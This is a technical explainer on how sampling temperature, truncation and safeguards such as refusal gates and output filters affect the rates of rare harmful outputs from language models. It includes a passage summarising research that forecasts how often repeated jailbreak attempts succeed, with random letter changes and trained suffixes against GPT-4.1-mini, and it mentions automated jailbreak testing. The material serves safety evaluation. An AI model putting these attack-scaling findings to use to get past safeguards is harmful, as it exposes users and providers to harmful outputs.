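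$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

A tester makes a small number of tries $n$ at each request, counts the successes and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version of the method takes the share of requests with no success in $n$ tries and multiplies it by $(n/N)^\alpha$ to estimate the share with no success in $N$ tries.

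In one of their experiments, the attack changed random letters and capitals in each request, and the target was GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted values were $\alpha = 0.37$ and $\beta = 2.14$, which give these shares:

| Tries per request | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 96% |

The measured share of requests that succeeded at least once in 1,000 tries was 92.6%. The researchers' method had forecast 89.4% using only 100 tries per request. A simpler calculation, which takes each request's observed success rate as exact, gave 77.2%. It assumes that a request with no success in the first 100 tries will never succeed, so its forecast hardly rises beyond that point.

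The full comparison covered three attacks, two target models and two judges, with the same 159 requests. The method's average error when forecasting from 100 tries to 1,000 was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler calculation. The method can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs. Using data from 200 tries per request, it predicted that attacks would succeed on 95% of requests after 466, 382 and 197 tries in three experiments. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

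The exponent can matter more than the success rate of a single try. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds trained suffixes to the request did better than random letter changes on the first try, but its exponent was only 0.16. Letter changes overtook it within 15 tries. (In one passage, Feng and colleagues write that a small $\alpha$ makes risk grow quickly, which contradicts their formula.)

In a simulation with a fixed total number of tries, using many requests with about ten tries each worked better than using a few requests with hundreds. The exponent depends on how many requests are nearly unbreakable, which is hard to estimate from a small set of requests.

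The Beta assumption passed the researchers' statistical check in 9 of 12 cases. The other cases tended to have more requests that almost always or almost never succeeded than the assumption predicts. Some requests may never succeed, in which case the share of requests that have succeeded levels off below 100% as tries increase. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this, but 100 failed tries aren't enough to distinguish an impossible request from one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries. The method's remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates.

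The forecasts also extrapolate by only a factor of ten in the number of tries, and both the forecasts and the measured results depend on the judge. For the letter-changing attack, the share of successes at 1,000 tries was 88.6% with a second judge, compared with 92.6% with the first. The judge's false alarms also accumulate as the number of tries grows.

### How temperature moves both forecasts

The forecasts in these studies describe models at $T = 1$. In the simplest case, it is easy to calculate what another temperature would do. If one token leads to harm and its probability is small, the log-odds rule divides $\ln q$ by $T$. The score then changes to

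$$-\ln\left(\frac{-\ln q}{T}\right) = \psi + \ln T$$

Every prompt's score moves by the same amount, so the line keeps its slope and shifts sideways. For the worked example, the rule gives these values:

| T | Worst of 100 prompts | Worst of 1,000 | Worst of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 in a million | 5 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 1% | 13% |

The harm probabilities of real prompts won't change together like this. Suppose one prompt leads to a harmful output through a series of choices between equally likely tokens, with a probability of 0.1% at every temperature, and another does so through a single token, with a probability of 0.01% at $T = 1$. At $T = 1.5$, the second prompt's probability rises to 0.2% and overtakes the first's. The ten highest scores can therefore belong to different prompts at different temperatures, and the line through them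 can have a different slope. Truncation can also reduce some harm probabilities to zero, and a probability of zero has no finite score.

Under greedy decoding, every harm probability is 0 or 1, so there is no line to fit. One forecast still carries over if the model chooses between two options with a single token. An option with a probability above 50% at $T = 1$ stays above 50% at every temperature, and greedy decoding always picks it, so the share of prompts that make the harmful option the likelier one is the same at all settings. Anthropic forecast this share in its multiple-choice test.

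Temperature changes the exponent in the forecast for repeated attempts. If the share of requests with a harm probability below $x$ is proportional to $x^\alpha$ at $T = 1$, and temperature $T$ changes each small probability $q$ to $q^{1/T}$, then the share below $x$ becomes proportional to $x^{\alpha T}$. The share of requests with no harmful output after $N$ attempts then falls as $N^{-\alpha T}$ instead of $N^{-\alpha}$.

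If every request follows the single-token rule, the fitted values from the GPT-4.1-mini example imply that about 79% of requests would produce a harmful output within 1,000 tries at $T = 0.7$, 90% at $T = 1$ and 97% at $T = 1.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the exponent does too, and repeating the same prompt stops raising these percentages.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because each attempt in Feng and colleagues' experiments also used a new version of the prompt, and temperature doesn't affect that source of variation.

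A tester who wants either forecast at another temperature therefore has to estimate the harm probabilities again at that temperature and refit the line or the Beta distribution. For short outputs, reweighting the existing samples may be enough. Re-estimating only the ten riskiest prompts from the old test isn't safe, because the riskiest prompts at the new temperature may have ranked much lower before.

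## Choosing the temperature and the decoding rules

A failure rate can't settle the choice of temperature until somebody has decided how many harmful answers they can tolerate. After that, the choice takes five steps:

1. For each kind of harm, set the largest acceptable number of harmful answers in a day or a year.
2. Divide that number by the number of answers the service gives in the same period. The result is the highest acceptable rate.
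3. For each candidate setting, estimate an upper bound on the rate of each harm.
4. Measure how useful and varied the answers are on the real task at the same settings.
5. Among the settings whose bounds are all below the limits, take the most useful one.

A setting here means the temperature, the truncation rule and the order in which the software applies them. Low temperatures have to pass the same test as high ones, because lowering the temperature can increase harm when a few prompts nearly always defeat the safety training.

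### A worked case

The numbers in this case are invented. An app gives 2 million answers a day, each with ten story ideas. Its team accepts at most 20 answers a day with hateful content, or one in 100,000.

The team tests four temperatures. At each one, it replays 1 million real prompts, generates one answer to each, and has people review every answer the judge flags. Based on a separate test on answers known to be hateful, the team assumes the judge catches at least 90% of hateful answers, so it divides its results by 0.9 to account for the ones the judge misses. To measure usefulness, editors take 300 requests at each temperature and count how many of the ten ideas are usable and different from the others.

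| T | Hateful answers found | Estimate per day | 95% upper bound per day | Usable, different ideas out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 4.1 ± 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 5.2 ± 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 6.7 | 17.2 | 5.9 ± 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 31 | 49 | 6.2 ± 0.2 |

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a test would find so few failures only 5% of the time, as in the rule of three. The first three settings pass, and $T = 1.2$ is the most useful of them. $T = 1.5$ gives slightly more ideas, but even the best estimate of its failure rate is above the limit.

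The test doesn't show that $T = 1.2$ is riskier than $T = 0.7$. If the two rates were equal, four failures would split 3–1 or 4–0, in either direction, about 62% of the time. The team only needs to know that both settings are safe enough, not which is safer.

When a team tests all four settings, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 20%. If the team then picks the most useful setting that passed, it may pick one that passed by luck. The simplest remedy is to fix the order of the settings before the test, go through them in that order and stop at the first one that fails. The team can then approve a setting that is over the limit only if the first such setting in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

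### When the bounds are too wide

One more hateful answer at $T = 1.2$ would have raised the bound to 20.3 a day, and the setting would have failed. A larger test is less sensitive to luck. If the reviewers find three hateful answers per million on average, the setting passes a test of 1 million answers about 65% of the time and a test of 4 million nearly always. The team should choose the test size in advance, because adding samples after a narrow failure and stopping as soon as the setting passes raises the chance of a wrong approval above 5%.

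More samples don't help with much rarer harms. Suppose the team also accepts at most one answer a year with usable instructions for making a weapon. At 730 million answers a year, that is a rate of about 1.4 in a billion. The tests find no such answer at any temperature, but the upper bound is still about 2,400 a year. To show by counting that a setting meets the limit, the team would need about 2.4 billion answers from that setting, none with such instructions.

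Four clean results also do not show that the settings are equally safe. Under the log-odds rule, a rate of one in a billion at $T = 0.7$ becomes one in 2 million at $T = 1$, which is 500 times as high. Even so, a test of 1 million answers at $T = 1$ would find no harmful answers 61% of the time.

The team could turn to importance sampling or splitting. Suppose that this gives estimates that it trusts to within a factor of ten:

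| T | Estimate per year | Range | Compared with a limit of one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.5 | Passes |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 to 6 | Undecided |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.3 to 30 | Undecided |
| 1.5 | 40 | 4 to 400 | Fails |

The estimate for $T = 1$ is below the limit, but the true number could be six times the limit, so $T = 1$ is undecided. The team can use $T = 0.7$ and give up almost two ideas out of ten compared with $T = 1.2$, or keep $T = 1.2$ and add a safeguard that reduces this harm at least thirtyfold, which would bring even the top of the range down to one a year.

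### Deciding on the refusal before sampling

Refusal-gated decoding, which Howard and colleagues developed, uses greedy decoding for refusals and the chosen temperature for everything else. For each prompt, the software starts a greedy answer and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. An answer that begins with "I" could still become "I cannot help", so the software continues. Once the text no longer fits any opening, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt. If the text still fits when the answer ends or reaches the length limit, the user gets the greedy refusal.

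The list combines a standard set of refusal phrases, a few the researchers wrote by hand, and 2 to 20 that they learned for each model. They kept a learned phrase only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals.

At $T = 2$, the gate raised the share of surviving greedy refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, averaged over seven models. For all seven, sampling with the gate at $T = 2$ was also safer than ordinary sampling at $T = 1$, in that a smaller share of greedily refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. For Qwen3.8-27B, that share was 6.3% with the gate at $T = 2$ and 14.2% without it at $T = 1$.

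The gate adds little overhead because a greedy answer that isn't a refusal usually stops matching the list within a few tokens. On prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the gate added 1.4 to 3.1 tokens on average and 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time. Writing a complete greedy answer first would nearly double the median response time. A variant that predicts the refusal from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, and skips the greedy start when the prediction is confident, added at most 0.5%.

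The gate also barely reduces variety. Since the software discards the greedy start, the sampled answer has the same distribution as it would without the gate. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding still got a sampled answer. Howard and colleagues also tried two classifiers that screen the prompt. These preserved a similar share of refusals, but on one test set they imposed greedy decoding on up to 77% of the prompts that the model would have answered.

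The gate adds no protection when the greedy answer is itself harmful. In the earlier example of a billion prompts, a perfect gate at $T = 1.5$ could remove all 4,642 harmful answers to ordinary prompts but none of the 812 to the vulnerable ones. The 812 are still fewer than the 910 at $T = 1$ without a gate.

Real gates miss some refusals. Of 8,512 greedy refusals by the seven models, the gate missed 715 in at least one run. More than a third of those were deflections, where the model turned to something else without saying no. The gate also doesn't help when a prompt's greedy answer is harmless but its sampled answers are sometimes harmful.

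With the gate, if the model refuses a harmless request under greedy decoding, every user who sends that request gets the refusal, whereas ordinary sampling sometimes gives an answer. At $T = 2$, the gate reduced the share of harmless test prompts that got an answer by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the test set. The tests covered only answers of up to 128 tokens from models with their reasoning turned off, so they leave out harm that develops later in a long answer.

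### Sampling only where it does little damage

Selective sampling applies the same idea to single tokens. Troshin and colleagues train a small classifier on the model's hidden states to recognise the few positions where sampling is most likely to spoil the answer. The software takes the greedy token at those positions and samples at a high temperature with min-p truncation elsewhere.

To create training data, the researchers took problems that the model had solved with greedy decoding. At each position in the solution, they tried each of the most probable next tokens and completed the rest greedily to see whether the answer was still right. About 500 training problems were enough.

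They compared methods by the area under a curve of accuracy against diversity, counting diversity only among correct answers:

| Test | Selective sampling | Min-p | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Variations on the same problems | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Prealgebra from competitions | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The gap between selective sampling and min-p was small up to $T = 0.5$ and grew at higher temperatures. A classifier trained on the competition problems also beat min-p on the variations, so the risky positions in different kinds of mathematics must have something in common.

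These results cover only arithmetic in one 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers say they didn't measure toxicity. To use the method against harm, a developer would need a classifier trained on tokens that lead to harmful answers, and a rare harm provides few examples. A developer who tried only the most probable tokens would never find a path to harm that begins with a one-in-a-million token, so truncation would have to remove that token. If the greedy token is the one that leads to harm, falling back on it makes harm more likely.

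### Training rare failures away

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find the rare failures that ordinary alignment training seldom samples. The second model learns to imitate the distribution

$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly low rewards count. This is a tilted distribution like the one Dorman and colleagues sample with Markov chains. It favours bad answers that the model is still fairly likely to give. At each step, training raises the average reward as usual and also lowers the probability of the bad answers that the second model has found. As the first model improves, the target moves with it.

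In a small demonstration, the researchers trained DistilGPT2 on a single prompt, "This man is a", with answers of at most two tokens. Because the answers were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a swear word exactly. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, while the new method kept reducing it to a much lower level. The average reward was almost the same for both methods.

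They then trained two larger models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. An answer counted as bad if a reward model scored it below a fixed threshold. At low rates of bad answers, the new method gave a better trade-off between that rate and average performance than standard training did. Models trained with the new method also appeared to resist an automated jailbreak attack better, although the test used only ten prompts.

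Each update takes about twice as much computation, so in these comparisons the new method made half as many updates as the others. Halving the updates worked because training had nearly converged. In settings where the models were still improving, the method did much worse than standard training with twice as many updates. It may also be harder to apply to a model that is already quite safe, because the second model then has few bad answers to learn from. The second model is deliberately harmful, so a developer has to protect it from theft. The tests of the larger models drew 50,000 and 10,000 answers per trained model, too few to measure rates near one in a million.

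How much training reduces the probability of a harmful token depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that training lowers the probability of a single harmful token from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ at $T = 1$, a factor of 100. Under the log-odds rule, the reduction is a factor of about 720 at $T = 0.7$ and about 22 at $T = 1.5$. A developer who plans to use a higher temperature therefore has to measure the reduction at that temperature.

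### What an output filter really removes

An output filter checks each finished answer and blocks the harmful ones. If it misses 1% of them, it seems to make harmful answers 100 times rarer. That is true only if it misses 1% of the harmful answers that the service really produces. With several kinds of harm, the rate after filtering is

$$p_{\text{after}} = \sum_k p_k\, m_k$$

where $p_k$ is the rate of harm $k$ before filtering and $m_k$ is the share of it that the filter misses. Here is another invented example:

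| | Harmful answers per million | Share missed | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common kinds | 9 | 1% | 0.09 |
| Rare kinds | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| All | 10 | 5.9% | 0.59 |

The filter reduces total harm about 17-fold, instead of the 100-fold that would have been measured on a test set of common failures. Rare kinds of failure make up a tenth of the harm before filtering and most of it afterwards.

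A higher temperature can raise the rate of harmful answers that get past the filter by a larger factor than the rate before filtering. If it doubles the common kinds of harmful answer and multiplies the rare kinds by 20, the unfiltered rate rises 3.8-fold, from 10 to 38 per million, while the filtered rate rises about 17-fold, to 10.2 per million. The developer therefore has to test the filter on harmful answers sampled at the temperature the service will use.

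There is some evidence that safeguards fail together in this way. At $T = 2$, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 8% of its greedy refusals under ordinary sampling. The refusal gate missed 2.5% of the greedy refusals. Of those, 40% turned into non-refusals, and the total loss was 1.1% of all greedy refusals. This is more than five times the 0.2% that would have been lost if the missed refusals had been typical. The model probably refuses less firmly on the prompts where it uses unusual wording.

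By the rule of three, showing that a filter misses at most 1% of one kind of harm requires testing it on about 300 examples of that kind and having it catch them all. The team in the worked case needs only a thirtyfold reduction in weapon instructions, so about 90 examples would be enough. Testers can seldom collect that many examples of a rare harm directly, but they can use harmful answers produced by importance sampling or splitting, as long as these resemble the ones the deployed model would give.

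The judge in the final test must also differ from the filter. If both are the same model with the same instructions, the judge will miss the same harmful answers that the filter missed, so it will find almost none in the filtered output. A filter also blocks some harmless answers. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the app in the worked case would block about 2,000 of them a day.

### Who controls the setting

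For some leading models, only the provider can choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests, and some values return an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page about an earlier version on Amazon's cloud service, states that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be at least 0.99. Anthropic also rejects any non-default value on two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

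A developer who builds on such a model can't trade safety for variety by changing the temperature. The procedure's table has only one row, and if the fixed setting doesn't meet the limits, the developer needs a safeguard or another model. The advantage is that a rate measured at that setting applies to everyone who uses the same version in the same way.

Sampling can still be truncated when a request omits the top-p setting. For Claude models that accept these parameters, AWS's *Request and Response* gives a default top-p of 0.999. This default would exclude a one-in-a-million token wherever more probable tokens already hold 99.9% of the probability.

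Some software accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, its request-forwarding service ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that model. A tester who used OpenRouter to compare the model at $T = 0.2$ and $T = 1$ would be sampling twice from the same distribution, and might conclude that temperature makes no difference to safety. Testers can quickly check for this by asking the model for a random city a few hundred times at each setting and comparing the spread of the answers.

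The programming interfaces for OpenAI, Gemini and Grok also have a temperature setting, according to TanStack, a software library for calling models from many providers. But TanStack's *sampling options to model options* warns that reasoning models don't all handle such parameters the same way and that some ignore temperature.

Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses the temperature and decoding rules. The developer can only recommend defaults, and these differ widely. Howard and colleagues list top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64 for the Gemma 4 models, and top-p 0.9 alone for Llama-3.1-8B. Some models also come with a penalty for repeating words, which further changes the probabilities.

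A rate of harmful outputs measured at the default settings is weak evidence of how an open model will behave once users can change those settings. With Llama's default truncation, 70.5% of its answers at $T = 1.5$ were gibberish, but a user who switches to a better truncation rule gets coherent text at the same temperature, and some of that text may be harmful. A developer who releases weights should test several combinations of temperature and truncation rule that people are likely to use, and publish each rate with its settings.

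### When an estimate goes out of date

Even a carefully measured rate applies only to the system and the users at the time of the test. These changes call for a new estimate:

- **A new model version.** Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes several changes from Opus 5 that affect requests without any change in the developer's code. The default effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, went from high to medium. At the same level, the new model tends to reason more. Anthropic also added a safety classifier for biology.
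- **A second model behind the same service.** When Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline a request, a developer can have another model answer it automatically, and the permitted ones are Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The harm rate of the service then depends on both models.
- **Different decoding or serving software.** A new truncation rule, a repetition penalty, a change in the order of operations or different serving software can matter as much as a new temperature.
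- **New users or uses.** A launch in another country, a younger audience, longer conversations or access to tools all change the prompts. So does a jailbreak that spreads on social media.
- **A new judge, filter or definition of harm.** The old count then measures something else.

Some changes are unannounced, so the team also has to keep counting harmful answers after release. If the app in the worked case averaged 17 hateful answers a day, its upper bound, and the failures were independent, it would produce 30 or more on fewer than one day in 100. Several such days in a month would mean that the rate has risen or that failures are arriving in clusters. The team should look at the prompts that led to these failures before it changes the temperature, because a lower setting won't help if one phrasing gets a harmful answer every time.
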